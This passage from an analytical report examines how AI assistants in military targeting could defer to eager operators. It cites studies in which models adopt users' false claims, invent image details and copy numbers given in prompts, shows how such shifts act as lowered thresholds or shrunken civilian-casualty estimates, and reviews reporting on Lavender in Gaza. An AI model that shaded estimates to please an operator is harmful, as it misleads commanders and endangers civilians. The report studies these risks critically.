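−5.99 (how rare launchers are) + 4.38 (the alarm) + 3.00 (the intercept) = 1.39.

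The sum is valid only if the alarm and the intercept are independent given what the vehicle is. If a second report merely repeats the intercept and the system counts it as new, the odds rise to 80 to 1, a calculated probability of almost 99 percent that the truck is a launcher.

When a fixed formula does this arithmetic, the operator's phrasing doesn't affect the result, though people still choose the inputs. When a language model reads the material and produces a probability, the operator's words can affect every term. If an analyst called the area "the rocket unit's backyard" and the model responded by putting launchers at about one in a hundred vehicles there, its estimate for the truck would rise from 80 to 94 percent. That increase would be reasonable only if the analyst knew how many launchers were in the area.

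The source given for a claim also affects how models respond to it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four current OpenAI and Anthropic models exam questions they had already answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it was the user's own belief. When the user reported that the tool had returned the answer, most models shifted nearly as much as when the tool itself returned it.

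In a targeting file, the sentence "the detector had this truck at 0.95" might carry nearly as much weight as a real output of 0.95. An operator who misremembered the score could push up the identification confidence without sounding eager, and nobody reading the summary could spot the error unless the file also included the detector's output.

In the same experiments, when half the suggested answers were right and half wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, against 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed credible sources only 27 percent of the time, against 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy reduced both kinds of updating. A model that is less swayed by an eager analyst might therefore also discount a new report that the truck belongs to a dairy.

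The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. If that holds for targeting, sending the estimate straight to a commander, without showing it to the analyst who pressed for it, would not remove the distortion.

### Why an upward shift acts like a lower threshold

The operator's words affect the last step, the summary, most directly because they are part of the request the model answers. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 80 percent for the truck and this headquarters requires 90. The analyst adds no evidence but asks for a nomination summary worded to convey 95 percent certainty.

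The deference slopes that Botas and colleagues measured, which relate a model's expressed log-odds to the user's apparent log-odds, give a rough idea of what might happen. If a neutral user counts as 50 percent, where the log-odds are zero, then

logit(q) = logit(p) + β · logit(v),

where p is the honest estimate, v the operator's apparent belief, β the slope and q the reported figure. The table uses three models' slopes on instructional prompts.

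| Model and slope | Odds multiplied by | 80 percent becomes | The 90 percent threshold acts like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 0.19 | 1.7 | 87 percent | 84 percent |
| Grok 4.6, 0.34 | 2.7 | 92 percent | 77 percent |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 0.65 | 6.8 | 96 percent | 57 percent |

The truck meets the threshold with the second and third slopes. These figures are illustrative, because the slopes come from general claims rather than target files. The example also assumes an unusually certain operator. In the experiment by Botas and colleagues, messages written from a believer's point of view conveyed 78 percent belief on average. At 78 percent, the three slopes would give 84, 86 and 90 percent, so the truck would reach the threshold only with the steepest slope.

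The last column follows from a general result. Let δ be the amount that deference adds to the log-odds, and t the threshold. A target goes forward if logit(p) + δ ≥ logit(t), which is the same condition as logit(p) ≥ logit(t) − δ. Solving for p gives an effective threshold of

t′ = t / (t + (1 − t)e^δ).

A constant upward shift therefore sends forward the same targets as a lower threshold would with honest estimates. With the steepest slope, a headquarters that believes it requires 90 percent confidence is in practice accepting 57 percent. Targets that only just pass would then be misidentified 43 times in 100, although the rule is meant to limit that risk to 10 in 100.

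A commander who openly lowers the threshold to 57 percent still sees that confidence in the truck's identification is 80 percent, but if the estimate itself is shifted, the commander sees 96 percent.

A constant shift also leaves the targets in the same order. A test that checks only whether real launchers rank above other vehicles would not detect the shift, so a developer could report excellent performance while every confidence figure was too high. In practice the shift would probably be uneven, because operators want some targets more than others. The most wanted targets would then move up the list as well as over the threshold, and lowering the threshold for all targets would not have the same effect.

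### Pressure on models that read images

A vision-language model reads the picture itself instead of a detector's score, so the operator's message may affect what the model reports seeing.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested this on five models that write out their reasoning before answering. They drew 462 questions from four sets of images: clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures, and photographs used to test for racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it first answered correctly, which were between 46 and 67 percent of the total. They then pressed a wrong answer in five ways, either in the same message as the question or after the model had answered. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer, averaged over all five.

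| How the user pressed the wrong answer | With the question | In a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 58% | 52% |
| Claimed authority | 45% | 35% |
| Agreement of other people | 40% | 41% |
| Stated belief | 30% | 33% |
| Strong conviction | 24% | 24% |

The bare assertion worked best, and still did when the researchers reworded the messages. A plausible reason is that a flat statement reads like one of the facts of the case, whereas "I am convinced" marks the claim as somebody's opinion. This explanation is consistent with the work on credible sources. The order of the weaker kinds of pressure is less certain.

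The models differed widely in how often they switched under pressure. When the pressure came with the question, Gemini 3 Flash switched in 17 percent of cases on average and Mistral Small 4 in 60 percent. Moving the pressure to a follow-up, after the model had already answered, lowered Grok 4.2's average from 37 to 11 percent but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 40 to 51 percent.

Islam and colleagues also had a panel of three language models judge whether the reasoning had shifted to agree with the user. The panel agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The reasoning and the answer nearly always changed together. On the clock questions, the change most often began in the model's description of the picture. The researchers treat that finding as exploratory, because annotators agreed less about where a change began than about whether there was one.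 If it holds up, a commander who asked for the reasoning behind a figure could receive a description of the truck that fits the analyst's claim and gives no reason for suspicion.

Pathology slides gave the worst results. Under follow-up pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning shifted toward the user on 96 percent of them, and even Gemini 3 Flash's did on 58 percent. These questions are the closest to target identification because they ask for a yes or no about an indistinct image while the user pushes for the opposite answer.

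The 150 pathology questions were also very hard for the models, which first answered between 79 and 99 correctly, when coin-flipping would have got about 75. Many of the correct answers were therefore probably lucky guesses, and a model that was guessing had little reason to hold its position. The very high rates are better evidence of how models behave when they cannot read an image than of how easily they abandon a clear view of one. That behavior still matters in targeting, where blurred and partly hidden objects are common.

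A further experiment tested whether the distorted reasoning caused the wrong answers. The researchers took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure and replaced its reasoning under pressure with the correct reasoning it had written earlier, leaving the image and the user's message unchanged. This corrected 79.2 percent of the wrong answers on the mathematical figures but only 31.4 percent on the pathology slides. Preserving an earlier analysis seems to help a good deal when the answer depends on a chain of deductions, but much less when it depends on what the model takes the image to show, as it would when identifying a truck under trees.

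Marks on an image can sway a model's answer just as a message can. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 50 images of coloured shapes that it had previously read correctly. Misleading marks on the images led it to the wrong answer in 88 percent of cases, and its explanations usually didn't mention them. Adding a misleading sentence raised the error rate to 98 percent, but the explanations then usually mentioned a cue. A model whose explanation mentions the operator's hint may therefore be following it just as closely as one whose explanation doesn't. Image analysts routinely circle and label objects, and these annotations might influence a model as much as hints in the written request.

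Doubts about image quality may also push confidence up. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that says the scan may have lost detail and asks what the model would answer with a better one. An operator could sincerely make the same request about a grainy drone frame, which would encourage the model to guess at details the frame does not show. The study also describes models changing their diagnoses under pressure from a superior or from group opinion. Islam and colleagues cite its finding that specialised medical training can make models change their answers more often, so an armed force could not assume that training a model on its own imagery would make the model's answers more stable.

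### Answers about images that are not there

Models sometimes invent what an image shows even when nobody pressures them. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open models 1,000 questions about images they had replaced with black rectangles. In 28.1 percent of the 9,000 cases, the model registered that the image was missing but still answered as though it could see one. The researchers inferred that it had registered the blank because statements such as "the image is completely black" became much more probable, as did a different choice of words in the answer. In a human study, 80 percent of these invented answers contained no sign that the image had been blank.

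Newer training seems to fix much of this problem. The two Qwen3-VL models refused to answer or pointed out that the image was blank in 93 to 98 percent of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72 percent. Size alone made the problem worse, as the small version of the older Qwen2.5-VL answered in 25.5 percent of cases and the large version in 40.1 percent.

Hong and Quan call the behaviour "visual sycophancy", but they applied no user pressure and use the term only for giving the kind of answer a user would expect. Their study is better evidence that models invent details than that they defer to users. This matters for targeting because if a file fails to load or a frame shows only cloud, a model asked to describe the launcher could still describe one.

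Telling a model to be careful may not prevent this. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models on questions about images they had never received, and nearly all of them became more likely to describe the missing image when instructed to base their statements on the visual evidence. Warning the model about the specific error seems to work better. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on civilian satellite and aerial images, with some questions about absent things, such as the position of a ship in a picture without one. When the prompt included a warning that a question might mention objects not in the image, the share of answers free of invented content rose by 4 to 7 percentage points in the three models tested.

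### Tests on military imagery

None of these pressure experiments used military imagery or had a trained analyst press the model. An analyst would give specific reasons rather than the stock sentences used in the experiments, and those reasons might mislead a model more effectively or contain evidence it should use. A few studies do test vision-language models on military images, but without an operator pressing the model.

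The closest benchmark is *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which is built from 10,738 satellite images of military scenes in 24 countries. One of its tasks mixes ordinary questions with misleading ones about facilities that are absent from the image. The 43 models tested answered 83 percent correctly on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored about 87 percent, and the best model exceeded 99 percent. The misleading questions resemble an operator's loaded questions, so these scores are mildly reassuring. However, the questions only presuppose something false, and the benchmark doesn't test how models respond when someone insists on the false claim after they have answered, or asks for a document that depends on it.

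Another task is to classify a site as civilian, military or dual-use. The average score was 61 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 30, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87, and Phi-3 Vision, a much smaller model, scored 97. Because all the images come from military scenes, a model that nearly always answered "military" would probably score very well. In a district where almost every building is civilian, the same model would mislabel most of them as military.

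Training sets can encourage that habit too. The small model in *SAMChat* (2025) learned to recognise surface-to-air missile sites by training on images of them, with civilian residential areas as the contrasting examples. A missile battery is easier to tell from a housing estate than from a water-treatment plant with similar circular structures, and an operator's opinion could sway the model most in the harder comparisons.

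A model may support even a correct answer with invented details. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a model describing a swing-like structure with a triangular roof in part of an aerial image where none is visible. They point out that training that rewards only the final answer gives the model little guidance about such errors. In a target summary, a reader could mistake such a detail for corroborating evidence.

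The radar model that Ramirez and colleagues trained was the least responsive to wording. It almost always returned the caption it had learned for a vehicle, even when they asked whether the vehicle was wheeled or tracked. An operator would have trouble pushing such a model toward a particular answer. The researchers regard this as a shortcoming, and they plan to train on more varied questions and phrasing so that the model can answer what an analyst asks. That training would also let the analyst's wording influence the answer.

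## How civilian-harm estimates are produced and how they can be pushed down

An analyst estimates civilian harm by judging which buildings a weapon would affect, how many people are inside, and how many of them it would hurt. Because these judgements are multiplied together, small changes in each can produce a large change in the estimate. An assistant that shaded each one to please an operator eager to strike could therefore lower the estimate substantially without writing anything plainly false.

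The 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, now public, describes the US method step by step, but a classified edition has since replaced it. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that the department stopped using casualty cut-offs in 2018 because it had not found them effective or useful. The cut-off is therefore a documented part of the older US method but may not be part of the current one, though orders could still set a numerical limit for a particular operation.

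### From a circle on a map to a casualty figure

The analyst first confirms that somebody has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The next step is to draw a circle, or a band around the target's outline. Its width is the *collateral effects radius*, the distance within which a weapon poses an unacceptable risk to people or buildings. The radius combines the reach of the weapon's fragments or blast with the likely error in where it lands. The analyst then works through up to five levels:

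1. The analyst applies one large radius that covers almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory, and identifies every civilian or protected object inside it. The analyst also checks whether civilians use the target itself and whether a strike could release chemicals or cause a flood.
2. A smaller radius covers precision-guided weapons as a class.
3. The radius now depends on the particular warhead and fuse. At the first three levels, a person standing unprotected at the edge should have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.
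4. The analyst assumes that civilians are indoors and picks a radius according to how well the nearby buildings resist blast. Most weapons must explode underground or inside the target. The limit is a 1 percent level of structural damage.
5. The analyst estimates casualties.

If the area contains no civilian objects at one of the first four levels, the estimate is normally "low" and the analysis stops without producing a casualty figure. If it does contain one, planners try to shrink the area or protect the object by changing the weapon, the fuse, the aimpoint or the direction of attack. Targets that civilians also use always go to the fifth level.

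The formula at that level is

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor.

The affected floor area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors, multiplied by the share of the building inside the radius. The density comes from a regional table that gives the number of people per 1,000 square feet for each building type by day, by night and during special events. The casualty factor is 1.0 for people outdoors and for buildings that the inner half of the radius touches, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half reaches. The analyst adds up the results for all the buildings and rounds up.

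This formula could have produced the figures of seven and four in the invented case of the house. Suppose the neighbours' home has 2,000 square feet of floor, 60 percent of it lies within the inner half of the radius, and the table gives five people per 1,000 square feet at night. The estimate for that home is 1.2 × 5 × 1.0 = 6, and one person in a workshop across the road makes seven. If the system's later claim that the neighbours had probably left halves the density, the home contributes three and the total falls to four, within the local commander's limit.

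Under the 2015 rules, the analyst compares separate totals for day, night and special events with the cut-off. If at least one total is at or below the cut-off, the target counts as "5 Low" and the commander may attack during the period that total covers. If all the totals exceed it, the strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated that authority. An assistant could therefore keep the decision at the local level by lowering just one total to the cut-off or below.

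When a target may escape, air controllers, forward observers and aircrew can make a faster "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method with a greater risk of error. A quick answer from an AI assistant would also be most tempting in these cases.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula covers people in or near the affected buildings at the time of the strike. It leaves out people who die weeks later because the strike cut off their water or electricity. If planners cannot protect a power line that serves civilians, but nothing else is at risk, the target is still rated "5 Low". Because the line has no residents, it adds nothing to the count, even if a hospital depends on it. The method does cover some indirect harm. Specialists estimate casualties from chemical releases and floods separately, and analysts add those estimates to the total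 when planners cannot prevent the hazard.

Analysts also leave out unpredictable passers-by and traffic, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as those from a hidden ammunition store. The instruction does not require the method for tank guns or for many aircraft guns and rockets. The calculation also does not account for target misidentification, which causes most collateral damage incidents according to a footnote in the instruction.

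A US strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 involved two of these gaps. According to Defense Daily's account of military documents, the bomb was meant for two snipers on the second floor of a building. It killed them but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The investigating general concluded that the officer would not have approved the strike had he known. The account does not involve an AI system, but it shows how badly a strike decision can go wrong when nobody knows who is in a building.

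These gaps would let an assistant distort a decision without changing the casualty estimate. If it mentioned a nearby pumping station to a cautious planner but not to an eager one, both would receive the same estimate, but only the cautious planner would know about the likely water shortage.

### Where judgement enters

The radius in each entry of a weapons table is set in advance, but operators, or an assistant working for them, can change the description that determines which entry applies. The table below lists the inputs that need judgement, with invented examples of how an assistant could skew each one to lower the estimate.

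| Input | What someone has to judge | A choice that would lower the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Building use | Whether a structure is a home, a shop or a ruin | Listing a shop with a flat above it as a shop, at night |
| Occupancy | Whether recent observation should replace the density in the table | Treating one quiet night of video as proof that few people are inside |
| Residents who have fled | How many left, and whether others moved in | Applying a report about the whole district to one street |
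| What counts as nearby | Where the target's outline or the aimpoint lies | Drawing the outline around one wing instead of the whole building |
| Building strength | What the walls are made of, and which building sets the radius | Using the nearest building when a weaker one stands just behind it |
| Shielding | Whether something between the target and a home would stop the blast or fragments | Accepting a garden wall as a shield |
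| Share affected | How much of a building lies inside the radius, to the nearest 5 percent | Recording 50 percent where 60 is the better reading |

Each of these choices is defensible and sometimes correct, since people do flee and walls do stop fragments. The system would be shading its estimates if it chose the lower estimate more often for operators who want to strike.

Several of the method's defaults are cautious. The radii in the tables are rounded up, the population densities are standard maximums, and analysts must count every structure that is not clearly uninhabitable. But analysts can override many of these defaults with current intelligence. If a ground commander has a more refined estimate of how many people are in a building, the analyst should use it instead of the table. This is reasonable, because the tables don't account for recent changes such as a school closing. But it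 replaces a cautious figure with one that depends on whatever summary of recent intelligence the analyst receives, which a language model could write.

The share of residents who have fled is especially easy to skew because the US formula has no separate entry for it. It is folded into the population density, so a reader sees only the result. Satellite images do little to verify it, since a house looks much the same whether it holds one family or three. In their 2009 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff required images less than 90 days old, but allowed 180 days if there were "no indications of change" in the area. In 2015 they told analysts who lacked images from the past 90 days to warn the commander of the added risk. An assistant could easily report "no indications of change" even if nobody had checked for changes.

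US forces have begun to test AI on this kind of information, on which casualty estimates depend. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes a prototype assistant that helps staff analyse data about the civilian environment. The centre built it on the Army's AskSage platform and piloted a link to the Maven Smart System. During an exercise, the pilot cut the time civil affairs staff needed to validate such information by 97 percent, and three Army corps asked for enhanced versions. The report gives no error rate and does not say that the assistant estimates casualties or slants its answers.

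The Joint Chiefs require analysts to record and brief some of their assumptions, including whether they used the nearest or the weakest building. Reviewers can then question those assumptions, but the requirement does not cover any earlier answers from the assistant.

### How small changes multiply

A simplified calculation shows how the changes combine. Suppose 40 people normally live in the affected buildings, half are still there, and the strike would kill or injure 60 percent of those present:

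40 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12 expected casualties.

An assistant now lowers each factor by a fifth, perhaps because one building looks disused, a report mentions more departures, and a wall might stop some fragments:

32 × 0.4 × 0.48 ≈ 6.

If a building has 40 residents, half are expected to be present, and the expected casualty rate among them is 60 percent, the forecast is 12 casualties. Lowering each of these three factors by 20 percent lowers the forecast by 49 percent, to about 6, because 0.8³ is about 0.51. If the cut-off for higher approval is 10, the strike no longer needs it. A 6 percent cut in each factor, to 37.6 residents, 47 percent present and a 56.4 percent casualty rate, would be enough to bring the forecast just below 10.

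Reviewing individual inputs offers limited protection. If a legal adviser doubts the claim about departures and restores that factor to 0.5, the forecast rises to 7.7. If the adviser also restores the number of residents to 40, the forecast rises to 9.6, which is still within the cut-off even though two of the three distortions have been corrected.

Honest errors also multiply, and they can raise the forecast as well as lower it. If all three factors were a fifth too high, the forecast would be about 21. When honest errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, all three are low only one time in eight, whereas an assistant responding to the same eager planner throughout would push all three down together. A reviewer with only one file could not tell whether the assistant or chance had lowered the estimate, because honest analysts might also produce an estimate of 6.

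In the real US method, a single classification can lower the estimate more than all three changes together. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, so reclassifying a building from the inner half of the radius to the outer half cuts its expected casualties by three-quarters, for example from 12 to three. An analyst who decides that a wall fully shields the building leaves it out of the estimate.

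### When the request contains a number

A planner can also affect the estimate by naming a figure, as in "this should come out at about four". The closest experiment concerns errors in text. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) used a test called ErrorBench, in which six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages. A human annotator had marked between three and seven errors in each. One version of the prompt gave a number two higher than the annotator's count, as in "This text has exactly 6 errors—find them", and another gave a number two lower. The stated numbers therefore differed by four for the same passage.

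| Model | Change in reported errors when the stated number rose by four |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.14 |

The GPT and Claude models repeated the higher number exactly in 93 to 100 percent of their answers. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, it listed the same error and invented five more. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported two errors instead of 11 when given the lower number.

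The number barely changed the two Gemini models' counts, but under every prompt they reported between two and three too few errors on average. A targeting aid with the same bias would underestimate civilian harm whether planners were eager or reluctant.

This may not be sycophancy. The prompt gave the number as a fact within an instruction, and a model might treat it as part of the task, as it would a request for exactly six examples. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the user would prefer a high or low count. Yang notes that the design cannot separate instruction-following from copying the number or from *anchoring*, the tendency of a judgement to move towards a number seen beforehand. The cause matters to a developer, because training a model not to flatter users might not stop it from following such an instruction. It makes no difference to the people near the target. If the evidence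 supports an estimate of seven casualties and the system reports four because the planner wrote "four", the commander receives the same wrong estimate either way.

A low count can also look well supported. On a measure that weights accuracy more than completeness, the error lists from GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored better when the models were given the lower number than when they were given no number. A likely reason is that the models kept the clearest errors and dropped the doubtful ones. A casualty estimate lowered this way might list only the residents seen on video, and a reviewer who checked every entry would find nothing wrong with it.

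Numbers can influence a model even when they are irrelevant to the question. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine, containing a low or a high number, before 100 factual questions, each with nine possible numerical answers. The average answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, moved down by 14 percent of the answer range after a low number and up by 20 percent after a high one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average answer moved down by 6 percent and up by 2 percent. Obedience and a wish to please don't explain this well, because the sentence didn't state an answer or reveal a preference.

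A request for a casualty estimate may well contain the cut-off that decides who approves the strike. For example, a planner might ask whether a strike is "within the limit of five". No study here has tested whether including that number pulls the model's estimate towards five.

Models do not always follow such numbers. Owusu and colleagues describe earlier work by two of their group, in which models resisted an anchor when they were confident and were susceptible when they were not, whether or not they were accurate. In the puzzle experiments on repeated pressure, models similarly gave way mostly on items they could not solve. A model has little reason to be confident in a forecast of how many people are in a house tonight, so a supplied number probably has the most effect on this kind of question.

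The size of the effect is hard to predict. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that high anchors mostly raised the estimates of six small and older open models, but by very different amounts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) ran an anchoring test in 2,430 versions, varying the model family, the system prompt, the question, the distance of the anchor and how the prompt presented it, among other things. In some versions the estimates moved strongly towards the anchor, and in others they moved strongly away from it. ErrorBench's figures are good evidence that a stated number can dominate a count, but because it used one wording for each condition, they are not a reliable guide to how much such a number would move a casualty forecast.

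### Why errors in this number go unnoticed

A force may eventually learn from wreckage, intercepted calls or a captured document whether it identified a target correctly. Checking a casualty forecast requires counting the dead and injured and establishing which were civilians, which often means searching rubble in a place the attacking force does not control. Marc Garlasco, a former US targeting official who later investigated airstrikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the military never checks its forecasts against actual deaths because it stopped ground investigations in 2015. He also recalled that planners used old census figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

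A Pentagon spokesman said that too many factors affect civilian casualties for statistics on a single estimation tool to be practical. Larry Lewis, who helped write a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed, pointing to differences between predicted and actual harm. The 2010 study recommended checking the tools against real-world data, as did a follow-up study in 2018, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*.

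The Department of War reports that its civilian protection centre shrank from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. Work on a central store of civilian-harm data stalled when the department ended the project behind it. Without such records, nobody can tell whether a new AI assistant has made civilian-harm forecasts better or worse.

Cut-offs also direct attention away from low estimates. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped lead the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily how they began. In October 2001 a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because the four people around him might be civilians. US Central Command then set limits in advance, partly so that a commander whose estimate was within the limit could end the argument with the lawyers. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during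 much of the Obama administration. A limit used this way also ends discussion of estimates that are wrongly low.

Gersten's account also suggests that the extra review could be light. He said that when he asked for permission to exceed a cut-off, his superiors agreed "100 times out of 100". If approval is that reliable, pushing an estimate below the cut-off may not change whether the strike happens, but fewer people would review the case and the recorded estimate would be lower. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, told the same publication that lower cut-offs lead to less civilian harm. Neither man's claim comes with a measurement, so it is uncertain how much the limits protected civilians.

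A cut-off for approving strikes produces underestimates among the approved strikes even when every analyst is honest. Suppose 30 proposed strikes would each cause 12 casualties on average, and the estimates are 6, 12 or 21 equally often. With a cut-off of 10, the local commander can approve only the ten strikes with an estimate of 6. The forecasts for those ten add up to 60 casualties, while the expected total is 120. A gap between the forecasts and a complete count of the dead would therefore not prove that an assistant had biased its estimates downward. Investigators would also need to know whether the gap was wider when the operator had seemed eager to strike.

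## What reporting on Gaza and Iran shows about AI-assisted targeting

Journalists have described how the Israeli military used AI to find targets in Gaza from October 2023 and, in much less detail, how the US military used it against Iran in 2026. The Gaza accounts come mainly from anonymous Israeli officers, and the Israeli military disputes many of them. The officers say their superiors wanted more targets than the usual procedures could supply, so their accounts give some idea of how an organisation's eagerness to strike affects its confidence ratings, thresholds and casualty limits.

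### The demand for targets

An account in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth says that about two days into the Gaza war, Herzi Halevi, then commander of the Israeli military, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. When Halevi said the army had not approved that many, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

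*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells this exchange and argues that AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply. The article, in +972 Magazine, both describes the war and argues against it. It cites the army's statement that it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war. That was more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

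These figures are better evidence of the demand than of what AI contributed. Strikes averaged 750 targets a day over the first two days (1,500 in total) and about 430 a day over 35 days (15,000 in total), so the pace fell after the opening days. Ben Daniel may still be right, because the army presumably began with targets it had prepared before the war and needed new ones when those ran out. Settling the point would require knowing how many of the later targets came from AI systems, which the army has not published.

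The officers who prepared targets were also under this pressure. In 2023, Abraham, an Israeli journalist, interviewed current and former intelligence staff about the Gospel, a system that marks buildings as possible targets. One said, in a passage that Common Dreams quotes, that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." Another officer later told Abraham about personally deciding to add some 1,200 people to a tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. That decision enlarged the pool of people whom the military might strike, without changing any identification confidence or civilian-harm estimate.

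### Lavender's ratings

Most of what the public knows about the ratings comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which Abraham wrote in partnership with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person came home.

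Abraham obtained slides and footage of a 2023 lecture by "Colonel Yoav", the commander of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The colonel described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence, independent of the anonymous officers' accounts, that staff could choose the threshold.

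In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain how such a rating can work. Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rehak, a computer scientist, discuss their paper on Lavender, published that June. According to Rehak, the system uses *positive-unlabeled learning*. Its training data contains a few confirmed militants and a very large number of people whose status is unknown, and the software scores each person by statistical resemblance to the confirmed militants. Rehak's list of the data behind the scores, which ranges from phone locations to family ties, comes from published journalism, so this analysis does not independently confirm the officers' accounts.

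Turning a resemblance score into a probability requires further assumptions, so a rating of 80 need not mean an 80 percent chance that someone is a militant. Suppose the military has confirmed a quarter of all militants, and that these are a random sample of militants. If 20 percent of the people with a certain pattern of calls and movements are confirmed militants, then about 80 percent of the people with that pattern are militants (0.20/0.25 = 0.80). Both assumptions are doubtful in Gaza. A senior officer, "B.", told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The military could therefore only guess how many there were, and the cases it had confirmed were probably not typical of them.

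People could raise the ratings themselves through the choice of training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. The software would then give higher ratings to civilians with similar phone and travel patterns. This is the reported practice in Gaza that comes closest to inflating identification confidence. But the cause was a decision about labels, and the rating would not depend on which officer looked it up or how much that officer wanted a target.

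The war may have raised some ratings without anyone intending it. In *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book on building a "target machine", the commander of Unit 8200 lists frequent changes of phone and address among the signs that someone may be a militant. The book does not name Lavender, whose actual inputs are unknown. If Lavender used those signs, bombing and displacement would have made many civilians look more like militants. One of Abraham's sources pointed out that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war.

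### The accuracy check and the lower threshold

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand. They judged that the system had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. Until then, the army had used Lavender only as an aid. After the check, it let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

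Sampling error matters less for this figure than what the staff were checking. With a sample of 300, for example, the true share would probably lie between 87 and 93 percent. But affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza, is a broader category than membership of its military wing, and one source asked whether it included someone who had left Hamas or who helped it without a salary. If the checkers counted such people as correct identifications, fewer than 90 percent of the sample were lawful targets.

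The check also applied only to the threshold in use at the time, and officers say the threshold changed. On days without enough targets above the usual rating, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." B. linked this to demand from above, saying, "We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets.'" At times the military also defined an operative more broadly, and the system then flagged police officers and civil defence staff.

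Lowering the threshold can bring accuracy below 90 percent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10,000 people are above the first threshold and 9,000 of them are militants. Lowering the threshold adds another 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 are militants. The list now contains 4,000 mistakes instead of 1,000, and its accuracy is 80 percent. The chance that a newly added person was correctly identified is only 70 percent, but an officer who remembers the sample check would assume it is 90 percent.

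The most widely repeated estimate of Lavender's errors is about 3,700 wrongly marked people, a tenth of the 37,000 whom Lavender reportedly marked. Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), a Turkish summary of Ben Daniel's article, gives this figure. According to B., however, 37,000 was the peak, and the total depended on where staff set the threshold. If they checked the sample at a stricter threshold than the one that produced the peak, the peak list probably contained more than 3,700 mistakes.

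A sycophantic aid that raised every rating could have produced much the same strike list as a lower threshold. In the officers' account, though, each person's rating stayed the same and humans changed the threshold, so a record of the threshold settings would show the change.

### Twenty seconds for each target

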